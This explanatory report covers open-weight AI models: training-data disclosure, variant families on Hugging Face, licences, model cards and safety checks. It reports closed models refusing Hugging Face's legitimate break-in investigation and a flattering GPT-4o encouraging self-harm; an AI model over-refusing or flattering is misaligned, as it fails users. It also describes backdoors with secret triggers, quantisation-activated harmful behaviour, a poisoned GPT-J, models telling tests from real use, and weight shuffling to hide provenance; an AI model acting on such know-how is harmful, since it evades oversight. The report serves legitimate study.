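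Unreleased training data can also mislead researchers who do not intend to repeat the training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from reinforcement learning, where spurious rewards worked as well as rewards for correct answers in some experiments. This can happen when the model has already seen the test questions in training, so that almost any further training brings out answers it had already learned. With an ordinary open-weight model, an outsider cannot search the training data to check.

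Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), avoids this because Ai2 published the training data, the code, the training logs and copies of the model from each stage of training. Ettinger and colleagues also filtered their reinforcement-learning set to remove material that appeared in the earlier training data, so researchers can measure what the rewards alone contribute. Others can trace the model's reasoning back to the documents it learned from.

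Heidari and colleagues used copies of Olmo from intermediate stages of training to find out when it learned to distinguish tests from real use, which the final weights alone could not have shown. The distinction was already present after pretraining. The first round of fine-tuning changed its direction and made it clearer, and later stages left the direction almost unchanged. A developer who wanted to weaken the distinction would therefore do better to start with the pretraining data and that first round than with the reinforcement learning at the end.

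A fully open model can also perform well for its size. On Ai2's own tests, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 70.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, but it trailed Qwen3 on a set of hard science questions, 57.5 to 67.3. Few universities could afford to repeat the training. Ettinger and colleagues needed 1,024 H100 processors for about 56 days to train the original 32-billion-parameter version, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. However, Ai2 also published smaller samples of the data for cheaper experiments.

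LLaMA shows how hard it is to reconstruct a model's training from a description. Weber, Fu and colleagues (*RedPajama*, 2024) tried to rebuild its training data from Meta's paper, which described each of seven sources in about a paragraph. The paper said the web pages came from five snapshots taken between 2017 and 2020, but not which ones, and gave no details of the program that filtered out low-quality pages. The researchers chose five snapshots from 2019 to 2023 and adjusted their own filter until the result was about the right size. They initially included Books3, a collection of books that Meta had used, but took it down because of copyright issues.

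The reconstruction came to about 1.2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 4.1 points below LLaMA-7B on HELM, a standard group of tests. Weber and colleagues suspected that differences in the data caused the gap, but they had also trained on older chips that forced them to use a less suitable number format and smaller adjustments to the weights. Without Meta's data, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Ai2, Snowflake and Salesforce still used RedPajama data to train their own models.

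However, *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that disclosure about training data had declined, and that in 2025 models with only open weights overtook fully open ones for the first time. One reason may be that developers who publish their training data also show copyright holders what they used, as in the Books3 episode.

### Private data, languages and specialised work

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use and fine-tune it on patient records without sending them to another company. If the hospital uses an outside host instead, the host receives the records. Choosing an open-weight model may not mean accepting much worse results, since Wolfrath and colleagues cite studies in which such models were competitive with closed ones at summarising medical evidence and extracting findings from radiology reports.

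A model that runs locally also keeps working when the internet connection fails and avoids the delay of sending data to a distant server. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) puts that delay at perhaps a few tens of milliseconds, which doesn't matter in a chat but could matter in a car or a rescue drone. Only fairly small models fit in such machines.

Users can also adapt a model to tasks its developer neglected. Miller and colleagues describe researchers who trained GPT-2 further on a large body of Spanish text and Llama 2 on Chinese instructions. Others added Chinese characters to a model's vocabulary, because a model that splits text into small fragments uses more tokens for the same sentence. Bengio and colleagues expect the same methods to help minority languages, but researchers have much less text to train on when a language is not as widely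 written as Spanish or Chinese.

The evidence for specialised work is more direct. In 2024, researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open-weight models on chemistry problems, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many tasks. Closed models have improved greatly since then, but the result shows that a small specialised model can beat a large general one of its own time, which is useful to a laboratory that wants to run one task cheaply. Specialists may also need a model that doesn't refuse legitimate work, as Hugging Face did in July 2026 when closed models refused to help with much of its investigation of a break-in.

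### Competition and the spread of power

Open weights should lower prices because several companies can host the same model. A customer who finds one host too expensive can move to another without changing models, which should push the price towards the cost of running the computers. Brookings argues that building on open models can be much cheaper over time than continually paying a closed provider, but gives no figures.

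Most hosts of Kimi K3 initially charged the same as Moonshot, which is less encouraging for price competition. Moonshot and Meta may also weaken this competition by requiring large hosting companies to sign separate agreements, though these can help pay for training.

Someone has to pay to train open-weight models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), an essay by a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, points out that open-source software depends mainly on contributed labour, while a model also needs a great deal of hardware and electricity. Open-weight developers who train their models on the outputs of closed ones rely on research that the closed companies paid for. An earlier overview by CSET warned that free models could reduce developers' revenue and discourage investment. Brookings replies that Linux and Android supported very profitable businesses,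 but concedes that the analogy is imperfect and that investors have put far less money into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

Open weights have spread influence among more developers, at least in research. Among the papers that Dong and colleagues studied, 95 per cent of those using a major closed provider used OpenAI's models. Of those using open-weight models, about 66 per cent used Meta's, 38 per cent used Alibaba's and 23 per cent used Mistral's. Open-weight use is still concentrated, but relying on Meta is less risky than relying on OpenAI because Meta cannot withdraw Llama weights that researchers have already downloaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* likewise found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their share of downloads to independent developers, community groups and Chinese companies. It also warned that downloads might be starting to concentrate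 again around DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Could vetted access do the same job?

A closed developer could let approved researchers study a model's internals without publishing the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service, already offers this kind of access to open-weight models, running them on shared machines and letting researchers read and edit the activations remotely. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used models hosted by NDIF for its experiments. A similar service for closed models would have an advantage over open weights because it would cover the most capable models.

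Closed developers have commercial reasons to limit researchers' access to their models because, as Miller and colleagues note, wider access could expose valuable intellectual property. A developer that chooses which researchers get access can also turn away its critics, and it can end a line of research by retiring the model. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, and the developer could promise to keep old versions running. But keeping many old models available is expensive, which is why providers retire them.

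If developers offered vetted access on firm terms, it could replace open weights for much of the research on models' internals, but not for local use, building new models or archiving. Researchers cannot measure how a model runs on a phone without putting it on the phone, and a version adapted for chemistry is much less useful to other laboratories if it cannot leave the developer's servers.

### Who can use the largest models?

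Few research groups can run a model the size of Kimi K3, let alone experiment on its internals. Even with much smaller models, limited computing power led Heidari and colleagues to edit the activations of only four of their six models, leaving out the two with 31 and 49 billion parameters.

Dong and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. The median open-weight model in the papers they studied had 8 billion parameters. They used the Gini index to measure how unevenly institutions shared in each kind of research. The index is 0 when every institution has an equal share and close to 1 when one has almost everything. In 2026 it was 0.90 for research on open-weight models above 70 billion parameters, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for research on closed models and on open-weight models of up to 10 billion.

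Researchers in richer countries also tend to use open-weight models more. In 2025, a country whose share of papers using these models was 10 percentage points higher had, on average, about 32 per cent higher GDP per person. Use of closed models was less closely linked to wealth, probably because a researcher can pay for a few thousand answers without buying processors. These are correlations, but they are evidence against the claim that free weights by themselves give poorer countries equal access.

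Shared services such as NDIF and commercial hosts reduce the problem, although their users give up some control and privacy. Large models can also help people who never run them, because developers can use them to make smaller ones. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models. Nvidia's researchers compressed a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to 8 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 4 billion, then published the compressed Mistral.

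Most of the research benefits described here came from models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. These benefits strongly support releasing models of that size, but they are a much weaker argument for releasing the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The main gains at that scale so far are a wider choice of hosting providers and better material for training smaller models.

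## How do variants of a released model multiply?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can alter them and publish the result, and others can then alter that copy. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report saying that Alibaba's Qwen family grows by roughly 180 to 210 variants a day. Variants appear this fast because making one costs far less than training a base model.

### Five ways to make a variant

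In full fine-tuning, the variant's maker continues training the model on new examples and lets every weight change. During training, a common set-up stores about 16 bytes per weight, which hold the weight itself, its latest adjustment and several running figures. For LLaMA-7B that comes to about 107 GB, more than a single H100 processor can hold. The result is a complete new model of 13.4 GB.

An adapter avoids most of this expense. The maker leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small addition to them. In the usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, the new weight matrix is

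W' = W + BA

Many matrices in LLaMA-7B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. A W of this size contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product, BA, has the same shape as W, yet the maker trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. But BA can shift the matrix's output in only eight independent directions. That is often enough for a new style or a narrow task, since the base model already has most of the ability it needs.

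An adapter usually covers many matrices. A rank-8 adapter on two matrices in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers has about 4.2 million trainable numbers, which fit in an 8.4 MB file at 16 bits each. The training program keeps running figures only for those numbers, so one good consumer graphics card is enough. The file is small enough to email, and a user who already has the base model can store dozens of adapters and switch between them.

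Merging needs no training at all. The maker takes several variants of one base model and combines their changes:

W_merged = W + Σ λ_i (W_i − W)

Here W_i is the weight matrix of variant i, and λ_i sets how much of its change to include. The variants need a common ancestor because two models trained separately can store similar abilities in different positions, so adding them position by position would produce nonsense. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, point out that fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so models from the same base keep their internal order. They found merging about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models.

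Quantised models rarely have variants of their own. In Horwitz and colleagues' data, 99.41 per cent had none. People who want to train a model further start from the more precise original.

Unlike the other four methods, distillation requires only the parent model's answers, not its weights. A developer can therefore distil a closed model, and American and Chinese companies are in dispute over this practice.

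| Method | Needs the parent's weights | Needs training | File for a LLaMA-7B variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, of every weight | 13.4 GB |
| Adapter | Yes | Yes, of a small addition | 8.4 MB in the case above |
| Merging | Yes, from related models | No | 13.4 GB |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | Yes | Usually not | About 3.9 GB |
| Distillation | No | Yes, of the model that learns | Depends on that model |

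### Alpaca and its descendants

Stanford's Alpaca combined distillation with full fine-tuning. In March 2023, its makers used OpenAI's closed model text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, modeled on 175 human-written tasks, for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA-7B on these examples for three hours on eight processors, for less than $100. This training took 24 processor-hours, compared with the roughly 82,000 Meta had used to train LLaMA-7B itself.

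In a small blind comparison, Alpaca's developers preferred its answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. This is weak evidence that the two models are equally good, but it shows that a university group could make a usable assistant for under $600.

Stanford opened a public demonstration on 13 March and closed it about a week later because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Alpaca also stated falsehoods fluently, naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, for example. After the demonstration closed, people could still make another Alpaca because the examples and training code remained public. A programmer soon reproduced the model as a LoRA adapter, training it within hours on a single consumer graphics card.

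Vicuna followed at the end of March. Its makers, from Berkeley and several other universities, adapted Alpaca's training code but started again from Meta's weights. They replaced Alpaca's examples with about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing site. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. GPT-4 scored its answers at more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's total, although GPT-4 probably gave higher scores to writing that sounded like ChatGPT. At first, they published only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's, because they had no right to pass on Meta's. Users had to add the differences to their own copy of LLaMA.

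In April another group connected Vicuna to an image-recognition model and trained the pair to answer questions about pictures. The result, LLaVA, was two generations removed from LLaMA and appeared within two months of Meta's announcement. A family tree based only on weights would trace LLaVA to Vicuna and LLaMA, but much of what it learned came from closed OpenAI models. Those models had written the replies in the ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna, as well as LLaVA's own training examples.

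### How large the families are

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. Uploaders can tag a model with its parent's name, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. One tree of ordinary size starts with a language model in IBM's Granite 3.1 family and contains 147 models over five generations. The base model has eighteen children, thirteen of them quantised copies and five fine-tuned. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have children.

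Family trees of models are generally much wider than they are deep. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, but only 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 of four. The same links produced almost 120 million pairs of siblings, possible only if a few parents have very many children. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most children.

Some lines are far longer, reaching nearly 40 generations. Some uploaders publish a series of copies from a single training run, and each copy can appear as the child of the one before, so a line of 40 generations may involve fewer than 40 developers. Horwitz and colleagues found more typical depths in a study of some 314,000 models. More than 96 per cent of vision models were one step from the base model, compared with 55 per cent of language models. Just over 5 per cent of language models were at least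 five steps away.

Variants also tend to change in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues compared the labels on related models and found that siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Base models are typically labeled with many languages, while their variants are labeled with one or a few, most often English. The labels don't measure ability, so a variant labeled only with English may still handle Spanish. But the pattern is a reason to be cautious about hoping that open weights will serve neglected languages, since most people who adapt a model evidently have English-speaking users in mind.

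Downloads are even more concentrated than descent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* listed the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Only 2,875 models appeared on these lists, about 0.15 per cent of those on Hugging Face, but they accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. In its spring review, Hugging Face (2026) attributes that 49.6 per cent to just 200 models, apparently mistaking the length of each weekly list for the total number of models listed.

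Many people now get a model from someone other than its developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that three groups that mainly convert models into more convenient formats accounted for more than 22 per cent of recent downloads. Companies' share of downloads fell from about 70 per cent before 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17 to 39 per cent.

Qwen has become the usual base for new variants of language models. Lambert and Brand found that its share of new variants rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent.

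### What the counts miss

Nobody knows how many Qwen variants there are. Hugging Face put the number at more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. In August it reported 151,448. The same month, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026). Lambert and Brand use a narrower definition than any of these, excluding copies that only repackage a model for home computers and models with five or fewer downloads. Even so, spam distorted their figures for June 2024.

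All of these counts omit private variants. A bank that fine-tunes Qwen on its own servers has no reason to upload the result, and companies and laboratories may well hold more variants than Hugging Face does. The counts also omit deleted models. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models listed as the source of other models were no longer on Hugging Face.

Missing labels are a bigger problem for the family trees. Horwitz and colleagues found a parent listed for fewer than 30 per cent of the models they examined. Some of the rest are base models, but many are variants whose makers did not list a parent. Laufer and colleagues could not place these variants in any family. They also treated each size of a release as a separate family, so the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 count as unrelated.

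It is often possible to recover a missing parent from the weights themselves. Horwitz and colleagues measured the distance between models i and j as

D_ij = ‖w_i − w_j‖²

where w_i is the list of model i's weights, or a small sample of them. A short distance suggests that two models are related, and a distance of zero means that one is an exact duplicate, which is common because users re-upload popular models unchanged. The upload dates then show which came first. In 99.73 per cent of documented pairs it was the parent.

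In tests on three model families with known links, the method found the right parent for 79 per cent of the Qwen models, 80 per cent of the Llama models and 85 per cent of the Stable Diffusion models, compared with 33, 19 and 51 per cent for the best earlier method. The makers of these models had documented them, so the method may do worse on the undocumented majority. It also can't detect distillation, because the two models need not have similar weights.

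The counts also include many models that hardly anyone uses. When *Economies of Open Intelligence* collected its data, the site had 1.88 million models. More than a million of them had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together these accounted for 2.4 per cent of all downloads. Automated software tests also inflate some of the larger download totals, such as that of OPT-125M, a small Meta model from 2022.

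A base model's own downloads understate its influence. In Horwitz and colleagues' data, half of the models with descendants had fewer downloads than their descendants combined.

### How flaws spread and corrections don't

A variant begins with all of its parent's weights, and further training mostly changes behavior that the new examples cover. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on questions about claims, for example, is unlikely to remove a bias in how the model judges job applicants. Tse and colleagues write that flaws such as biases and weaknesses to hostile inputs can pass from a base model to the products built on it, and they warn that these products may all fail together. More than two thirds of new variants come from Qwen, so a customer who buys from two suppliers to be safe may get the same flaw from both.

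Flaws can also enter a model after its release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that an open-weight model often passes between many people, in several countries, before it reaches a user. Any of them can add a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, and it may be hard to find out later who did it. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to.

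Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models to show when a developer can withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for all users. It could not have done this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

Variants make the problem worse, because publishing a corrected base model does not fix the models people have already made from the old one. The maker of each variant has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights, which requires the original training examples and continued interest in the project. An old adapter may work with the new base, but it was trained on the old weights, so the maker should test the combination again. Someone must then produce a new quantised copy, and the user must download it.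 In a line five generations long, every maker has to update their own model. Many will have stopped working on theirs, since Hugging Face reports that engagement with a model lasts about six weeks on average.

Lambert and Brand's download totals for May 2026 give some idea of how readily people adopt a new version.

| Original | Downloads | Revised version | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 24.8 million | R1-0528 | 8.8 million |
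| DeepSeek V3 | 16.5 million | V3-0324 | 5.2 million |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 58.7 million | v0.3 | 31.3 million |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 42 million | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 152.4 million |

The originals had a head start of three to five months, which probably explains only part of the gap in the first three rows. The Llama figures show that many users will switch when a new version is attractive enough. All four revisions offered general improvements, though, and users might act faster on a warning about a dangerous fault. The developer would have to get that warning to them through the news or the download page.

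Deleting a base model doesn't end its use. When Runway's page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, disappeared from Hugging Face, it left 3,038 broken references in other models' records, but the variants kept working. Other accounts uploaded the model again, and two of these copies accounted for 3.5 per cent of the downloads of all models that appeared on the site between August 2024 and August 2025.

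## What licences, documentation and quality checks do the variants carry?

People who upload a variant to Hugging Face can label it with a licence and attach a model card, a document covering the model's origin, intended uses, test results and limits. Hugging Face requires neither, and no outside body checks them. A variant's licence and documentation therefore depend on the terms of its base model and on how much of the paperwork its maker passed on.

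### What the licences ask of a variant's maker

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires anyone who distributes a variant to include a copy of the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and begin the variant's name with "Llama". The naming rule also covers models distilled from Llama's outputs. A company needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4 came out. A start-up that passes 700 million users later can keep using that version. Fortune (2023) described the same clause in the Llama 2 terms as a move to lock out rivals. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same threshold and naming rule.

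Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forms part of the licence, prohibits uses such as fraud, warfare and the operation of critical infrastructure. It also prohibits removing safety measures, so anyone who trains a variant to stop refusing harmful requests breaks the licence, regardless of how people then use the variant. Another clause withholds the licence for multimodal models from individuals and companies based in the European Union. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released accept images as well as text, so a company based in Berlin may not fine-tune either, although it may use a product that someone else has built on one.

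BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022, came with a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). This kind of licence lets anyone use, change and sell a model, except for purposes the licence forbids. BLOOM's licence forbids thirteen, including giving medical advice. The maker of a variant may add other terms but must pass on these prohibitions as binding conditions.

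The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences have no such list. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, counted 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT among the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face in January 2026.

| | Llama 4 licence | BLOOM's RAIL | Apache 2.0 and MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on company size | 700 million monthly users at release | None | None |
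| Forbidden uses | Long list | Thirteen | None |
| Regional exclusion | EU, for multimodal models | None | None |
| Duties of a variant's maker | Enclose the licence, credit Llama, put "Llama" first in the name | Pass on the forbidden uses | Keep the licence text and copyright notices; under Apache, also mark changed files |

Under some newer licences, a company's rights depend on its revenue. Mistral released its coding model Devstral 2 in December 2025 under what it calls a modified MIT licence. The clause Willison (2026) quotes gives no rights to companies with monthly revenue above $20 million, and it explicitly covers variants made by third parties. Chinese developers mostly restrict only their flagship models, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the business news site Huxiu. Alibaba added conditions to Qwen3.8-Max but kept Apache 2.0 for the 27-billion-parameter version.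 DeepSeek kept V4-Pro under MIT but raised its own peak-hour prices by 350 per cent at the same time.

### Who can enforce the terms?

Open-source licences usually rest on copyright, so anyone who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy the work. Chae and colleagues think model weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, because it requires a human author and an algorithm sets the weights, but there is no settled precedent. If they are right, a developer has to rely on contract, which binds only people who accepted it. People who click "I Accept" on Meta's download form have accepted its terms, but someone who downloads a relabelled Llama variant from a stranger's page may never have seen them, and US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

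The licensor has the right to enforce the licence. Llama's licensor is Meta, which can end the licence and require the user to delete the model. Any dispute goes to the courts of California. BLOOM's licence names "the participants of BigScience" as licensor. BigScience had more than 1,000 researchers, and it is unclear which of them would pay for a lawsuit. A person harmed by a forbidden use is not a party to either licence.

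No developer appears to have sued the maker of a variant for breaking an open-weight licence. Meta's takedown requests in 2023 worked because the hosting companies complied, so no court had to decide whether Meta held a copyright in the weights. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on LLaMA. Meta called this unauthorised but had no means of stopping it. Meta has also not publicly objected to some open breaches, such as the name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which does not start with "Llama" even though the licence requires it.

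Developers who want payment have more reason to enforce their terms. The Kimi K2.5 licence keeps K2's rule that large companies must display the model's name in their products. In March 2026, users of Cursor's coding model, Composer 2, spotted references to Kimi and asked for an explanation. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on K2.5, and said its own training accounted for about three quarters of the computation behind the model.

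The stricter Kimi K3 clause depends on a hosting company's total revenue, however little of it comes from Kimi. Huxiu points out that a start-up earning $19 million a year entirely from hosting models needs no agreement, while a giant cloud company needs one as soon as it offers K3 to customers. Moonshot has discussed revenue shares of up to 30 per cent with DigitalOcean, Microsoft and others, but by August 2026 no company accounts showed significant income from such deals. Such licences can restrain large companies, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they are much weaker against an anonymous person who wants to use a model for fraud.

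### How licences change on the way down

Makers of variants often replace the licence they received. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and variant and found that the licences differed in 14.98 per cent. Some of these changes are lawful, but most replaced a restrictive licence with a more permissive one, as when variants of Google's Gemma appeared under Apache 2.0 or MIT. Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on a variant to include the agreement, with its list of forbidden uses. People who download the relabelled variant think they have rights that its maker could not give them.

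In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences into the software built on models. They collected the records of 364,917 datasets and 1.63 million models, picked the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", and searched GitHub for Python programs that load them. This left 136,375 software projects using 6,999 of these models. They sorted the licences into categories and looked for conflicts between the terms at each step.

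| Step | Links examined | Links in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% |
| Model to software | 362,424 | 35.5% |

In 84.9 per cent of the conflicts at the second step, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's, and the software using it had a permissive one. Only 0.4 per cent of the software using such models had a licence in the same category.

The headline rate of 35.5 per cent depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the rules from an earlier study to the model-to-software step, the rate fell to 1.1 per cent, and with the European Commission's licensing tool it was 3.2 per cent. Those rules were designed for ordinary software and overlook restrictions on use, so they miss real conflicts. But 35.5 per cent is probably too high, because many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face when they run and contain no weights.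 Their developers can put their own code under MIT without claiming to relicense the model. It is safer to conclude that software developers rarely repeat a model's use restrictions than that a third of them have broken a licence.

Even models with permissive licences tend to lack the accompanying documents. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with the permissive MIT, Apache or BSD licences. It found that 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice. Of 16,408 GitHub applications built on such models, 74.2 per cent had both for their own code. Among applications that used a model with both, only 5.75 per cent kept the model's notice.

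These figures probably overstate the legal risk, because a developer who labelled a model "MIT" would struggle to persuade a court that nobody had permission to use it. But if no file names a copyright holder, a company that wants to confirm its rights does not know whom to ask.

### What the model cards leave out

Chae and colleagues also examined the documentation of the same 500 models for four items.

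| Item | Models that had it |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
| Fields specifically about safety | 376 |
| An acceptable-use policy | 106 |

These are the most popular models. Across the whole site, only 67 per cent of models had a card in Laufer and colleagues' data. The safety figure also overstates how much safety information the cards contain. Many of their safety sections only warn that the model may produce harmful content, without stating which tests the developer ran, under what conditions, or how the model failed. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords from a US government list of AI risks. They found terms about information security in 288 cards and about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, but a keyword search can't distinguish a test result from a disclaimer.

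The cards also rarely include a standard account of which other models influenced the released one, for example by writing its training examples or scoring its answers. A company that fine-tunes such a model therefore can't tell where the model's tendency to refuse certain requests came from. Casper and colleagues add that many cards omit how much dangerous material the developer filtered out of the training data, which makes it hard to explain why filtering succeeds in some models and fails in others.

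The amount of safety documentation depended mainly on who made the model and had almost no relation to its popularity. Meta's and Google's model cards used many of the safety terms, while Qwen's used few. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Since most new variants of language models are built on Qwen, many makers of variants have probably never read the policy.

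Laufer and colleagues found that a variant's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 per cent of variants' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Hugging Face's training software can write such a card. It fills in the training settings and the loss, but puts "More information needed" under "Intended uses & limitations".

Many makers don't name the parent model, which leaves readers of a short model card without a link to the parent's full one. Even with that link, the parent's safety results may not hold for the variant, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and only new tests would show whether it has.

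### What a downloader can check

A model file that attacks the computer is the easiest danger to guard against. Many older models are stored in pickle, a Python format that can run code as soon as someone opens the file. In early 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face with malicious code, including one that gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded it. Hugging Face has since promoted safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and a description of their layout, so opening the file runs no code. Hugging Face also scans older files, but in February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that the scanner had missed. Safetensors also doesn't protect against malicious code in the separate program files that come with some models.

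A user can compare a file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one on the download page. A match confirms that the file arrived unchanged, but the uploader may not be who the user thinks. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with an altered copy of GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The company edited the weights so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. The altered copy's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points.

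Hidden behaviour is much harder to find because there are too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a secret trigger only five tokens long could be any of 10²⁵ sequences. Inspecting the original file may not help either. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich made models that behaved normally at full precision but became harmful, for instance writing insecure code, once the user quantised them.

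Quantisation can also reduce quality in ways that automatic tests miss. Researchers at the Canadian AI company Cohere found in 2024 that a 1.7 per cent drop in a model's automatic test scores in Japanese corresponded to a 16 per cent drop in human judges' ratings. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open can run on Apple's desktop computers. Its 816 billion weights would take up about 1,630 GB at 16 bits each, so desktop users will almost certainly run a compressed copy. Scores measured at higher precision may not apply to that copy.

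Customers of a hosting company can't inspect the model file. In 2025 Moonshot found that Kimi K2 made many more errors when calling software tools on some hosts than on Moonshot's own service. It published a test so customers could compare hosts.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard affair

A published score may also belong to a different model than the one released. When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it announced that Maverick, the larger of the two models, had scored 1417 on Arena, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the small print, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". Users soon noticed that the version on Arena wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji, while the one they had downloaded did not.

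Arena then released more than 2,000 of the paired answers that people had voted on. It said Meta should have made clearer that the Arena entry was a custom version tuned to please human voters, and it changed its rules. It also tested the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd, below models that were many months old. A Meta vice-president denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions and blamed uneven quality on hosts that were still adjusting their software. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

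*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper by researchers at Cohere and several universities, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the release. Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even when nobody cheats. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest will average about two standard errors above their true level. This effect is far too small to explain a fall from second place to 32nd. Most of the fall must have come from Meta testing a different model. Arena disputed parts of the paper.

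People discovered the switch within days because Maverick was famous and Arena could test the public version. A variant with a few hundred downloads gets no such attention. From 2023, Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used the same tests and machines to evaluate more than 13,000 models, many of them variants made by individuals. It closed the leaderboard in March 2025, partly because the tests had become outdated. Most variants now have only the scores their makers report, if any.

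### Tracing a variant to its parent

Better tracing would solve several of these problems, because anyone who knows a variant's parent can look up the parent's licence and test results. If the uploader hasn't named the parent, Horwitz and colleagues' method can often find it from the distance between two models' weights.

That method assumes the maker isn't hiding anything. Someone who wants to disguise a copy can reorder the neurons in a layer:

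W₂ f(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x)

Here W₁ and W₂ are neighbouring weight matrices, f is a function applied to each neuron separately, and P is a matrix that shuffles the neurons. Shuffling keeps the output the same but moves the weights, so the distance between the two models becomes large.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Stanford, describes a test for whether two models have a common origin. The test matches each neuron in one model with the neuron in the other that responds most similarly to the same text. Related models produce consistent matches even if someone has shuffled their neurons to disguise the connection. A simpler test in the same paper, for models that nobody has disguised, identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models.

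If the weights are unavailable, an investigator can only compare the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the results of such a test on more than 600 small models. Of every 100 models the test flagged, 5 to 10 were not variants of the suspected parent (90 to 95 per cent precision), and it missed 10 to 20 of every 100 that were (80 to 90 per cent recall). False alarms would be more common in a search of all of Hugging Face, where nearly all pairs of models are unrelated.

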